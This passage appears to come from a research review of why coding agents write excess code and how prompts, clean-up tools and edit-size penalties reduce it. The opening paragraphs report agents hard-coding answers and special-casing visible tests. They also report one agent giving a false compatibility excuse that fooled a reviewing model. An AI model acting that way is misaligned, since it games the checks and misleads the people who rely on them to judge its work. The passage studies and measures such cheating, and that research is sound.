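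Another option is to show the agent some tests and hold others back. This catches hard-coded answers well, but failing a held-out test is weak evidence that the agent meant to cheat. Across the three agents on the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, nine programs passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Four were sincere attempts, three used narrow heuristics and two had hard-coded answers. Three more heuristic programs passed every test. Such errors are a serious weakness in a study of cheating. Failing sincere programs matters less in a training reward, because wrong answers shouldn't earn full marks anyway. The heuristic programs that pass are a bigger problem there, because they do earn full marks.

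Zhao and colleagues added more demanding visible tests, which combine features, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, rose by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed for several other programs. They suggest that such tests help when the agent could already combine the features but lacked a reason to, and can backfire when it isn't able to.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to strengthen developers' existing tests in two stages. It first generated tests for lines that were related to the developer patch but that no existing test ran. It then had a model write incorrect patches that passed the tests, and generated new tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2% for an earlier method. Of 11,041 patches by leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184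 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent fell to fifth place, with its resolve rate dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Generated tests can be too strict, rejecting correct patches that differ from the developers'. Yu and colleagues loosened tests when they rejected a patch that at least two of three language models considered equivalent to the developers', so the result relies partly on those models' judgement. In one of their examples, developers had asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches that didn't do so passed the original tests. All 25 fail a new test that uses a password that isn't text. Someone relying on the original tests could mistake the conversion for a needless defensive check, although the new test shows that leaving it out is a bug.

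Agents can write some of the missing tests. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs, and tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught 22.7% of the ones the benchmark's tests missed.

A language model can also look for special-casing by reading the code, though this works better on small programs. On the clear contest problems, Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught every known case with one false alarm, and that held-out tests added little. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review cheating attempts, the models caught 86% to 89% of those on contest problems but only 42% to 65% of those on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, an agent had claimed that code contradicting the task was needed for compatibility with older versions, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

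## Why training on test results produces excess code

A pass/fail reward directly explains special-casing, but its connection with needless rewrites and needless checks is less obvious. The reward ignores the size of a patch, yet training with it changed the size of edits in experiments with small models.

### Training on correctness alone

Ke and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair faulty programs, with a reward that depended only on test results. They trained separately on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To create the training data, they had the model add bugs to working solutions, which produced more than 10,000 faulty programs in each language. They tested the trained models on 164 Python bugs that people had planted and 352 Verilog bugs that language models had planted.

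To track correctness and edit size together, they defined a measure called $\text{fix}_p@k$. Let $X$ be the faulty program, $Y$ the original working one and $Y'$ the model's repair. The distance $D$ counts the lines inserted, deleted or replaced between two programs. A repair counts if it passes all the tests and

$$\frac{D(X, Y')}{D(X, Y)} \le p$$

where $p$ is the tolerance. Suppose undoing a bug changes one line. A passing repair that changes one line counts at a tolerance of 1, and one that changes two lines counts only at a tolerance of 2 or more. A passing rewrite of eight lines counts at neither tolerance, but it does count towards Pass@1.

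The $k$ is the number of attempts. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts count, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With a single attempt, this is $c/n$. Ke and colleagues drew 20 attempts per bug and removed comments and formatting before comparing lines. The table gives the results before and after training on correctness alone. An edit is minimal if it counts at a tolerance of 1. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

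| Model and language | Pass@1 | Passing with a minimal edit | Minimal edits among passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36% → 68.37% | 36.70% → 8.49% | 64% → 12% |
| 7B, Python | 86.28% → 89.82% | 60.67% → 47.44% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91% → 47.90% | 34.08% → 18.55% | 74% → 39% |
| 3B, Python | 53.78% → 80.52% | 33.72% → 34.27% | 63% → 43% |

In Verilog, the larger model repaired more programs after training but almost stopped making minimal repairs. Even with ten attempts per bug, it made a minimal repair for only 10% of the bugs, down from 54% before training. About 65% of its passing repairs changed more than twice as many lines as necessary, up from 15%.

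The 3B model in Python is a partial exception, since its minimal repairs did not become rarer. But it repaired far more programs than before, and nearly all of the additional repairs were larger edits.

The excess code seems to come from the reward rather than from the data or the amount of training. When Ke and colleagues repeated the runs with the same data and settings but added an edit penalty to the reward, minimal repairs became more common in all four cases.

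The habit of rewriting also carried over to a language the model hadn't trained on. After correctness-only training in Python, the 7B model made minimal repairs to 11% of the Verilog programs, down from 36%. This time correctness fell too, with Pass@1 in Verilog dropping from 57% to 49%.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone and measured an average excess edit distance of 0.189, compared with 0.050 when the reward also depended on edit size. The model still made large edits after correctness-only training, but it is unclear whether the training caused them, because there is no matching figure for the untrained model. The nearest one, 0.089, comes from a test with a different number of bugs per function.

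Training on test results can't be the only cause of excess code, since about 30% of the 7B model's passing Python repairs were larger than necessary before that training. GPT-4, which Ke and colleagues tested without further training, repaired 69.5% of the Verilog programs but only 2.3% with a minimal edit. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training to explain why.

### Why a rewrite can be the easier way to pass

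If every passing repair earns the same reward, training can make edits larger only if large edits pass more often than small ones. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a difficult bug. In six, it changes a line or two, and in the other two it rewrites the function.

| Type of attempt | Passed | Failed | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 2 | 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Rewrite | 2 | 0 | +2 |

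Half of the attempts pass, so GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. Most small edits fail, so training makes rewrites more likely on balance. Training on easy bugs doesn't correct this, because when all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero.

Rewrites are likely to pass more often than small repairs in this setting, because a small repair works only if the model finds the fault. Ke and colleagues gave the model a full description of the problem along with the faulty code, so it could ignore that code and solve the problem from the description. They also asked for the complete fixed program, so a rewrite was little extra work. They conclude that the model makes large changes to hit on a correct solution without locating the error. Comparing the pass rates of small and large edits during training would directly test whether rewrites pass more often.

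An agent working in a repository usually has a bug report instead of a full description, and it can't regenerate thousands of lines from memory. Ke and colleagues expect models working on whole files or projects to write patches directly, which favours smaller edits. The incentive to rewrite may therefore be much weaker for such an agent, although it can still replace a whole function when it can't find the faulty line.

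The experiment is also more about rewriting code than adding it. In the rounding example from the first section, the model trained on correctness alone replaced the function with a shorter one that fails on empty input, where the original returned zero. So these runs are good evidence that training on tests can teach a small model to discard working code, but they don't show that it teaches models to add unnecessary checks.

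### Leftovers from debugging

While looking for a bug, an agent may add print statements, write a script that reproduces the error, or try a change that doesn't help. If it doesn't remove these, they end up in the patch. Goel and colleagues expected this to explain much of the unneeded code. Before the main study, they decided to accept the explanation if at least 40% of the unneeded blocks came from debugging and to reject it if less than 15% did.

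They replayed each agent's edits one at a time and traced every block of the final patch to the last step that had written or deleted any of its lines. Simple rules identified some steps, such as edits that add only print statements, and GPT-6.1 Sol classified the rest from the surrounding actions. The code blocks on SWE-bench Verified break down as follows:

| What the agent was doing | Needed blocks | Unneeded blocks | Share unneeded |
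|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 9,799 | 3,315 | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 1,074 | 438 | 29% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 182 | 120 | 40% |
| Reproducing the bug | 76 | 33 | 30% |
| Undoing earlier changes | 71 | 79 | 53% |

Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, 83% came from steps where the agent wrote the fix, and only 154 (3.9%) came from debugging steps. Code from a failed hypothesis is more likely to be unneeded than code from a fix, but very little of it remains in the final patch. The result was similar for the longer tasks in DeepSWE, where 72% of the unneeded code came from the fix and 22% from revisions.

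Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on counting code separately from tests, which they decided to do after a pilot with two models. Across all kinds of blocks, debugging accounts for 25.7% of the unneeded ones, which falls between the two thresholds. But nearly all of those debugging blocks are regression tests that the agent wrote before the fix, and they look unneeded only because the benchmark replaces the test files before grading.

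The method also counts a block as part of the fix if the agent first wrote it while debugging and later revised it. But even counting every revision of a fix as debugging raises the share only to 14.8%. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with 89% of the labels on whether a step was debugging, but no person checked the labels.

Earlier agents may have been less tidy, since METR had to delete leftover debugging files from some of the patches its maintainers reviewed. The problem is harder to fix in current models because, although a harness could remove stray print statements automatically, most of the unneeded code is written as part of the solution.

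### Size, reasoning and difficulty

Perhaps models write too much code because they aren't good enough, or don't think for long enough, to find the simple solution. If so, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce the excess, and harder bugs should increase it.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 models at two levels of reasoning. With more reasoning, the average excess fell for 11 of them and rose for 8. These five show the range:

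| Model | Excess edit distance, less → more reasoning | Added cognitive complexity, less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.151 → 0.114 | 0.72 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 1.22 → 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 → 0.299 | 0.79 → 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.36 → 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 → 0.395 | 1.56 → 2.31 |

These averages cover only passing repairs, so the two figures in a cell may come from slightly different sets of functions. When Zhu and colleagues compared only functions that a model had repaired both with and without reasoning, the effect of reasoning still varied between models. GPT-5.4 is the strongest evidence against the idea that more reasoning helps, because with reasoning it made larger edits and repaired fewer functions, 72% compared with 77%.

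Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. The excess was 0.159 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder and 0.220 for the 480-billion-parameter version, which also repaired slightly fewer functions. Ke and colleagues tested a 3B and a 7B model before any extra training. Minimal edits made up a larger share of the 7B model's passing repairs than of the 3B model's in Python, but a smaller share in Verilog.

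Difficulty fares no better as an explanation. Zhu and colleagues list the six types of bug most associated with large edits:

| Bug | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong start or end of a slice | 0.874 | 0.353 | 1.25 |
| Wrong position in a list | 0.780 | 0.244 | 1.14 |
| Reversed sort order | 0.709 | 0.239 | 0.80 |
| Wrong comparison, such as `<` for `<=` | 0.799 | 0.210 | 0.78 |
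| Inverted condition | 0.778 | 0.207 | 1.46 |
| Wrong check for a special case | 0.791 | 0.205 | 0.94 |

Of these six, reversed sorting was the hardest to repair, but it led to much smaller edits than the slice errors. The slice figure may be based on few functions, because only three of the original 400 tasks contain such a bug. Still, the table gives no evidence that models rewrite the most code when a bug is hardest to repair.

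Limited ability doesn't fit the data as a general explanation for excess code. More capable models tend to make smaller edits in these repair tests, but on DeepSWE the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code. Ability may well matter for particular bugs, since a model that can't find a fault has more reason to rewrite.

### Raters who prefer thorough answers

Developers also train language models on judgements by people or other models. If raters tend to prefer answers that validate their input and handle several formats, a model will learn to add this code whether or not the user needs it. Suppose two answers fix the username bug, and one also handles missing names. A rater who reads both quickly could easily prefer the one with the extra check because it looks more careful. Training with DPO or a learned reward would then reinforce whatever the preferred answers have in common,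 including length.

None of the studies in this section provides direct evidence of this for code. Ke et al. and Zhu et al. trained models on test results and edit size, not on opinions of the code, and Goel et al. examined finished models whose training they didn't control.

The closest finding suggests the opposite. The three developers in the study by Zhu and colleagues nearly always found the smaller of two repairs easier to review. But they were comparing edits to the same faulty program, and the questions were about ease of review and faithfulness to the original. Someone shown only two finished answers and asked which is better might choose differently. One could test this by showing raters pairs of passing repairs that differ only in needless checks, asking which they prefer overall, and then training a model on the results.

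### Extra code as a bet on hidden tests

An agent usually can't see the tests that will decide its reward, and it may not know exactly what the user wants. Under these conditions, adding a check can be a sensible bet. Let $q$ be the chance that the check turns a failing patch into a passing one, and $h$ the chance that it turns a passing patch into a failing one. With a pass/fail reward, the expected gain is

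$$q - h$$

Suppose there is a 3% chance that a hidden test omits the username and a 1% chance that handling this case breaks another test. Adding a check for a missing username then raises the expected reward by 0.02, even though it doesn't change the reward 96% of the time. The reward formula has no term for the time people spend reading the check, so even a tiny advantage is enough for training to favor adding it.

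This extra code sometimes helps users too. Goel and colleagues examined code that the tests didn't require, and in over a third of cases the developers' own version behaved the same way. In the Django password example, a conversion that looked needless prevented a bug. Zhu and colleagues found that defensive checks were the most common feature of the largest edits they classified, and they think the models behave as if the user had asked for robust code rather than a local repair.

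But this is an interpretation, and none of these studies tested it by varying the model's uncertainty. The models made smaller edits when asked to preserve the original code, which fits the idea that they had misjudged what the user wanted. But an instruction can override a habit whatever its origin, so the result fits equally well if the habit came from raters or from training on tests. Full rewrites, which are almost as common as defensive checks among the largest edits, are also hard to explain as a precaution, because they can break code that already worked. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with hidden tests that include unusual inputs and one without, and see whether the first copy writes more defensive checks.

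### Which causes have the best evidence

The explanation with the strongest support is that the reward doesn't depend on code size, because Ke and colleagues changed only the reward and the edits changed with it. The next is that models add code in case hidden tests check for it. This follows from how the reward works and fits the kind of code that models add, but the evidence is indirect. A preference among raters for thorough answers is also plausible, but these studies didn't test it. Limited ability is a weaker explanation, because larger models and more reasoning don't reliably help. Leftover debugging code is the weakest, since Goel and colleagues looked for it and found little.

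This ranking is better supported for single functions than for repositories. The controlled experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, which could pass by rewriting a short program from its description. The evidence shows that large agents add most of their unneeded code along with the fix, but it doesn't show what taught them to write it. Finding out would require training an agent on repository tasks with tests as the only reward and measuring its unneeded code throughout training.

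## Reducing excess code without retraining

Most people who use coding agents can't retrain the model, but they can ask it for smaller edits or remove unneeded code from the finished patch. Both take far fewer resources than training, so training with a simplicity reward is only worth the effort if it works better than they do.

### Asking for smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues repeated their repair tests with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the end of the request, to measure the effect of that clause. They used the same 400 damaged functions and left all the other instructions unchanged.

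Over 50 model settings, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%, and Pass@1 rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in every setting, and Pass@1 rose in 40 of them. These five show the range, with the figure for the standard request first:

| Model | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.395 → 0.226 | 2.31 → 1.35 | 0.723 → 0.810 |
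| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 → 0.157 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.808 → 0.835 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 → 0.171 | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.820 → 0.782 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.140 → 0.071 | 0.69 → 0.28 | 0.770 → 0.873 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 → 0.056 | 0.08 → 0.16 | 0.918 → 0.932 |

The clause probably helps correctness because the original code is damaged in only one or two places, and a model that leaves the rest alone has fewer chances to break it. The clause could hinder a model if a function needed a new design, but these tests contain no such functions.

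The clause also doesn't remove the large differences between models. GPT-5.5 with the clause still has more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

Stronger wording can reduce the excess further. Zhu and colleagues tried several instructions on Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Excess edit distance | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.790 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 0.803 |
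| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 0.813 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 0.808 |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 0.793 |

The three-line limit produced the smallest edits, but every correct repair in this test set changes only one or two lines, so the limit never ruled out the right fix. Someone with a real bug doesn't know how many lines the fix needs, so the instruction to find the bug first is more practical. Its effect fits the idea from the previous section that models rewrite code when they haven't located the fault.

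### Instructions to agents in repositories

For whole repositories, the evidence seems to point the other way. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared the successful patches of 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developer patches. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers. They then grouped the systems by what their prompts say about patch size:

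| Prompt | Changed lines compared with the developer patch |
|---|---|
| Asks explicitly for small patches | +209% |
| Only implies that patches should be small | +50% |
| Contains no such guidance | +191% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that how a system works matters far more than how its prompt is worded. Systems that repeatedly revise their patches changed 406% more lines than the developers did, compared with 96% more for the other systems.

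This is compatible with the result for single functions, because the studies compared different things. Zhu and colleagues gave the same model the same function with and without the clause, while Luo and colleagues compared systems that also differ in their models, tools and methods. A team whose agent writes long patches has a reason to add an instruction against them, so the instruction could work and still appear mostly in verbose systems. Luo and colleagues say they found associations, not causes. Their groups are also small, so one very verbose system can change an average considerably.

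The two studies also measure code differently. Luo and colleagues count every changed line, including new tests and scripts that reproduce the bug, while Zhu and colleagues measure a single function after removing comments. An instruction to fix a bug with few changes may not stop an agent from adding tests.

A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same repository tasks with and without the instruction. Goel and colleagues planned to test a preservation prompt but didn't run the experiment. Agents did respond to the prompt in some experiments that changed nothing else. Instructions to write cleaner code made programs less verbose in SlopCodeBench, and a list of interfaces increased reuse in RepoReuse. Neither result shows how much a prompt can shrink a repository patch, but they make it unlikely that agents ignore such requests.

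### A second model that shortens the patch

Luo and colleagues propose leaving the agent unchanged and passing its finished patch to another model. Their system, RECAP, uses Qwen3.5-27B, which they trained to shorten patches. The model reads the bug report, the relevant code and the patch, then writes a new patch. In one example, the original patch handled four security settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks, and RECAP replaced them with one loop.

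For most of the training examples, GPT-5.2 wrote a long patch for a bug that already had a concise developer patch. It either padded the developer patch, for instance by rewriting whole functions or recreating existing helpers, or wrote one from scratch. The refiner learned to turn each long patch into the developer patch. Some examples started with a concise patch and left it unchanged, so that the refiner wouldn't learn to alter every patch.

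They applied RECAP to patches from four systems, and also gave the same material to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to shorten the patch. Each cell gives the number of tasks resolved out of 500, followed by the changed lines compared with the developer patch:

| System | Original patches | Shortened by Sonnet 4.5 | Shortened by RECAP | RECAP with a test check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254, +18% | 215, +1% | 258, −10% | 280, −8% |
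| SWE-agent | 333, +691% | 303, +42% | 357, +25% | 375, +52% |
| Moatless | 354, +133% | 310, +22% | 350, +5% | 378, +14% |
| OpenHands | 359, +127% | 330, +8% | 363, −3% | 382, +15% |

Sonnet 4.5 shortened the patches, but each system lost 29 to 44 resolved tasks, about 11% of the total. A capable model asked to tidy working patches can therefore break many of them, at least when it can't run the code.

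RECAP did much better, reducing the average excess in changed lines from 242% to 4% while resolving slightly more tasks overall. Across the four systems, it repaired 121 patches that had failed but broke 93 of the 1,300 that had worked (7%). A user whose patch already works therefore risks having it broken without benefiting from the repairs.

Luo and colleagues take the repairs as a sign that needless code caused the failures. That may be true of some failures, but RECAP also gives a second model, the refiner, another attempt at the bug. Giving the refiner the same bug report and code without the patch would show how many of these bugs it can fix on its own.

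In the last column, RECAP keeps the shortened patch only if it passes the benchmark's tests, and otherwise returns the original. The same tests decide the final score, so this version can never lose a resolved task. Outside a benchmark, nobody has the hidden tests in advance. Luo and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model judges whether a patch is safe to shorten. That version broke 74 working patches instead of 93, but repaired only 107.

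The two stages of RECAP's training had opposite effects on correctness. Before training, the refiner left an average of 293 tasks resolved per system. Supervised fine-tuning on the short patches made its patches shorter but lowered the average to 276. DPO then raised it to 332, using the developer patch as the preferred answer and the refiner's own longer patches as the rejected ones. It isn't obvious why rejecting longer patches would restore correctness, but the developer patches may also have been correct more often than the refiner's, in which case the comparison could have taught it both brevity and correctness.

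### Removing blocks from a finished patch

On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues tried three simpler clean-up methods that do not use the hidden tests. They judged the results by their stricter standard, which also counts a block as needed if removing it undoes behaviour shared with the developer patch.

A clean-up can fail by removing needed code or by leaving unneeded code in place. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were really unneeded. Recall is the share of all unneeded blocks that the method removed. Suppose a patch has ten code blocks, six needed and four unneeded:

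| Clean-up | Unneeded blocks removed | Needed blocks removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Eager | 3 | 3 | 3/6 | 3/4 |

The eager clean-up removes more of the excess, but half of the code it deletes is needed. Deleting a single needed block can break the patch, so low precision is usually a more serious problem than leaving some excess behind.

These are the results for the three methods:

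| Method | Code blocks removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's tests first pass | 150 of 7,419 | – | – | 97.3% |
| Ask the model to justify each block | 1,238 of 13,729 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Remove blocks while available tests pass | 863 of 5,060 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping an agent once its own tests pass does little to reduce excess code. Agents often keep editing after that point, but mostly to add tests or documentation, or to make changes they later undo. In 2,939 cases, the patch already worked when the tests passed and the agent kept editing, but the later edits changed the code in only 208. Most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed, which is consistent with agents writing it as part of the fix.

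For the second method, Goel and colleagues gave each model its finished patch and the bug report, and asked it to justify every block and remove any it couldn't justify. In a few cases, a closely related model did this instead. The models removed only 2.6% of the blocks that the task tests required. Among the blocks that the tests didn't require, they removed 40.5% of those that changed behaviour the developers had left alone, but only 14.7% of those whose behaviour matched the developers' code. So the models can identify some unrequested additions that the tests don't detect, but they kept most of the excess code.

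The third method, pruning, undoes one block at a time and runs the agent's own tests and the repository's regression tests after each. If they all pass, the block stays out. Pruning never removes the last code block. It found nearly twice as much of the unneeded code as the models' own review did, but more than half of what it deleted was needed.

The username patch from the section on measurement shows how this happens. Blocks 1 and 2 correct the English-letter and any-script checks, and block 3 adds unrequested handling of missing names. If the agent's only test covers the English-letter check, pruning keeps block 1 and deletes the other two. The shorter patch then fixes only the half of the bug that the agent tested, and the any-script check still accepts a name that ends in a line break. Pruning has fitted the code to the visible tests, much as special-casing does.

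An agent's tests can also protect unneeded code. If the agent had written a test for missing names, pruning would have kept block 3. In a simulation of all the patches, the agents' tests protected 23% of the unneeded blocks.

The 89.1% makes pruning look safer than it is. Of the 2,495 patches in this trial, 1,468 had only one code block, so pruning couldn't change their code. All the failures were among the other 1,027 patches, about 26% of which stopped resolving their tasks. Most patches weren't eligible for the trial, usually because the agent had left no test command that Goel and colleagues could run separately.

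Combining the methods doesn't help much. When Goel and colleagues removed only the blocks that both pruning and the model's review had selected, precision was 67.7%, recall was 27.1%, and 98.3% of patches still worked, which is close to what the review achieves alone. Unneeded blocks are easy to remove once they are identified. When they used the stricter standard to choose the blocks and removed all 2,717 at once, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed.

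Goel and colleagues suggest pruning the example patches used in supervised fine-tuning, so that models learn from leaner code. The task tests are available during training, so any example that pruning breaks can be discarded. But if those tests cover only the English-letter check, pruning with them would still delete block 2. Over a third of the agent code that wasn't needed to pass the task tests matched the developers' behaviour, so training on examples without such code could teach a model to leave out parts of the fix.

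## Rewards that penalise the size of an edit

An edit penalty trains the model to make smaller edits by lowering the reward for a repair as its edit grows, whereas prompts and clean-up tools deal with a model that already writes too much. It is hard to decide how much weight to give edit size relative to correctness. If the penalty is too weak, the model may go on rewriting functions, and if it is too strong, the model may get a higher reward for a tiny edit that fixes nothing than for a larger one that works.

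### Penalising only correct repairs

Ke and colleagues call their method edit-aware GRPO, or EA-GRPO. It keeps the GRPO procedure described in the first section and changes only the reward. For a faulty program $X$ and a repair $o$, the edit cost is the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the faulty program:

$$D_{EC}(X, o) = \frac{D(X, o)}{|X|}$$

The model makes eight attempts at each bug, and the training program then works out the rewards in three steps.

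1. It runs the tests. If the share of attempts that pass is below a threshold $\alpha$, there is no penalty, and each attempt gets 1 for passing or 0 for failing.
2. If enough attempts pass, it compares the edit cost of each passing repair with the mean and standard deviation for all the passing repairs in the group:

$$P_i = \sigma\left(\frac{D_{EC}(X, o_i) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

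3. It subtracts a fraction of $P_i$ from the reward of each passing repair. Failed repairs still get 0.

$$R_i = 1 - \beta P_i$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ke and colleagues got their highest Pass@1 with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With eight attempts, a threshold of 0.8 means at least seven must pass.

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so at this coefficient a correct repair always gets a reward of at least 0.95. A wrong repair gets no extra reward for being short. The method doesn't require knowing the smallest possible repair, because it compares the model's repairs only with each other.

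Suppose all eight repairs pass. Four change 10% of the lines and four change 30%, so the mean is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points.

| Lines changed | Standard deviations from the mean | Penalty $P_i$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.269 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.269 = 0.987 |
| 30% | +1 | 0.731 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.731 = 0.963 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward (0.975) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.012), so a difference of only 0.023 between the rewards gives the small edits an advantage of +1 and the large ones −1. Passing and failing attempts get the same advantages when half of a group passes, even though their rewards differ by 1.

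If one of the eight attempts fails, the failure accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards, and the size of the edit hardly counts:

| Group | Small passing edit | Large passing edit | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pass | +1 | −1 | – |
| Seven pass, one fails | about +0.41 | about +0.34 | about −2.64 |

So the model learns mainly about correctness from bugs it sometimes fails to fix, and only about size from bugs it always fixes.

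When every attempt passes, the coefficient $\beta$ does not affect the advantages, because doubling it doubles both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation. At a threshold of 0.8, $\beta$ therefore matters only in groups where exactly seven attempts pass.

### Results of EA-GRPO

Ke and colleagues compared EA-GRPO with the untrained model, with a prompt asking for minimal changes, and with GRPO that rewards only correctness. Each cell gives Pass@1, followed by the share of attempts that pass with an edit no larger than the one that undoes the bug.

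| Model and language | Untrained | Prompt | Correctness only | EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3%, 60.7% | 87.2%, 66.5% | 89.8%, 47.4% | 91.2%, 81.6% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8%, 33.7% | 50.9%, 32.1% | 80.5%, 34.3% | 79.1%, 68.0% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4%, 36.7% | 57.1%, 38.0% | 68.4%, 8.5% | 68.7%, 68.1% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9%, 34.1% | 44.5%, 34.2% | 47.9%, 18.6% | 52.6%, 37.4% |

In three of the four cases, the model trained with the penalty also repaired more programs than the one trained on correctness alone. The exception is the 3B model in Python, which scored 1.47 points lower on Pass@1 but made minimal repairs twice as often.

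That loss is larger when the model gets several tries. With ten attempts per bug, the 3B model solved 81.1% of the Python bugs after EA-GRPO, compared with 88.4% after correctness-only training and 86.5% before any training. After EA-GRPO, it solved hardly more bugs with ten attempts than with one, so it had apparently settled on nearly the same repair each time. This matters for systems that generate several patches and pick the best. The 7B model showed no loss relative to correctness-only training in Python, and almost none in Verilog.

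After training, 99% of the 7B model's passing repairs in Verilog were minimal. That figure may overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar bugs, because the training and test programs come from the same collection and language models planted the bugs in both. In the Python test, where people planted the bugs, the share was 90%. For the 3B model in Verilog, 71% of passing repairs were minimal, compared with 74% before training. The penalty kept that model's edits from growing as they did under correctness-only training, but didn't make its typical repair smaller.

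Prompting had little effect on these small models and inconsistent effects on larger ones. Asking GPT-4 for minimal changes to Verilog code raised its share of minimal repairs from 2.3% to 22.1% but lowered its Pass@1 from 69.5% to 56.0%. The same request raised both figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Ke and colleagues also varied the threshold and the coefficient for the 7B model in Python:

| Threshold $\alpha$ | Coefficient $\beta$ | Pass@1 | Passing with a minimal edit |
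|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| no penalty | – | 89.8% | 47.4% |

They argue that penalising every group would make the model neglect correctness. But with the coefficient at 0.05, removing the threshold lowered Pass@1 by less than half a point, which makes sense because a correct repair still receives a reward of at least 0.95. The coefficient seems to matter more. Raising it to 0.25 increases the advantage of small edits over large ones from about 0.07 to 0.39 in groups with one failure, and Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points. The lowest Pass@1 came from a run that changed both settings, so it's unclear which was responsible.

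Smaller edits also made the model faster. In speculative decoding, a program proposes the next several tokens and the model checks them all at once. When the proposed tokens are copied from the faulty code, they are correct wherever the model leaves that code unchanged. In Verilog, the 7B model's speed rose from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second after EA-GRPO, but fell to 15.9 after correctness-only training.

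### A penalty that can outweigh correctness

Zhu and colleagues chose a reward with no such guarantee for correct repairs. It uses the excess edit distance from the section on measurement, which is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair. With $M$ as the repair and $e(M)$ as its excess,

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e(M) & \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails or isn't valid code} \end{cases}$$

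| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest repair | 0 | 0.1 |
| Passes with a moderate excess | 0.1 | 0 |
| Passes but adds 60 tokens of checks to a 100-token function | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Fails | any | −0.2 |

A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores below a failure. Under this reward, a model that habitually makes such repairs would score higher by submitting broken code, and higher still by learning to make smaller edits. The third row is the example used earlier to explain excess edit distance.

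The size of the smallest repair is the same for every attempt at a bug, so subtracting it doesn't affect which passing repair scores highest. It only changes how large a passing repair can be before it scores below a failure.

Zhu and colleagues describe comparing each reward with the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the method works this way, small differences in edit size stay small, and the pressure to shorten repairs fades as they approach the smallest possible repair. EA-GRPO, by contrast, enlarges whatever difference remains when every repair in a group passes.

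The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs, each with one to ten planted bugs. They then tested it on repairing 400 other programs, first with the types of bug it had trained on and then with 20 new types, such as `break` in place of `continue` or `any` in place of `all`. They also used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to check whether the training had damaged the model's general coding ability.

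Besides reinforcement learning, they tried DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the smallest possible repairs, as described in the first section. They also tried rejection-sampled fine-tuning, which trained the model on the three smallest of its own repairs that passed, out of eight attempts at each program.

| Training | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess edit distance, new bugs | Added cognitive complexity, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
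|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 32.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 0.006 | 17.7% |
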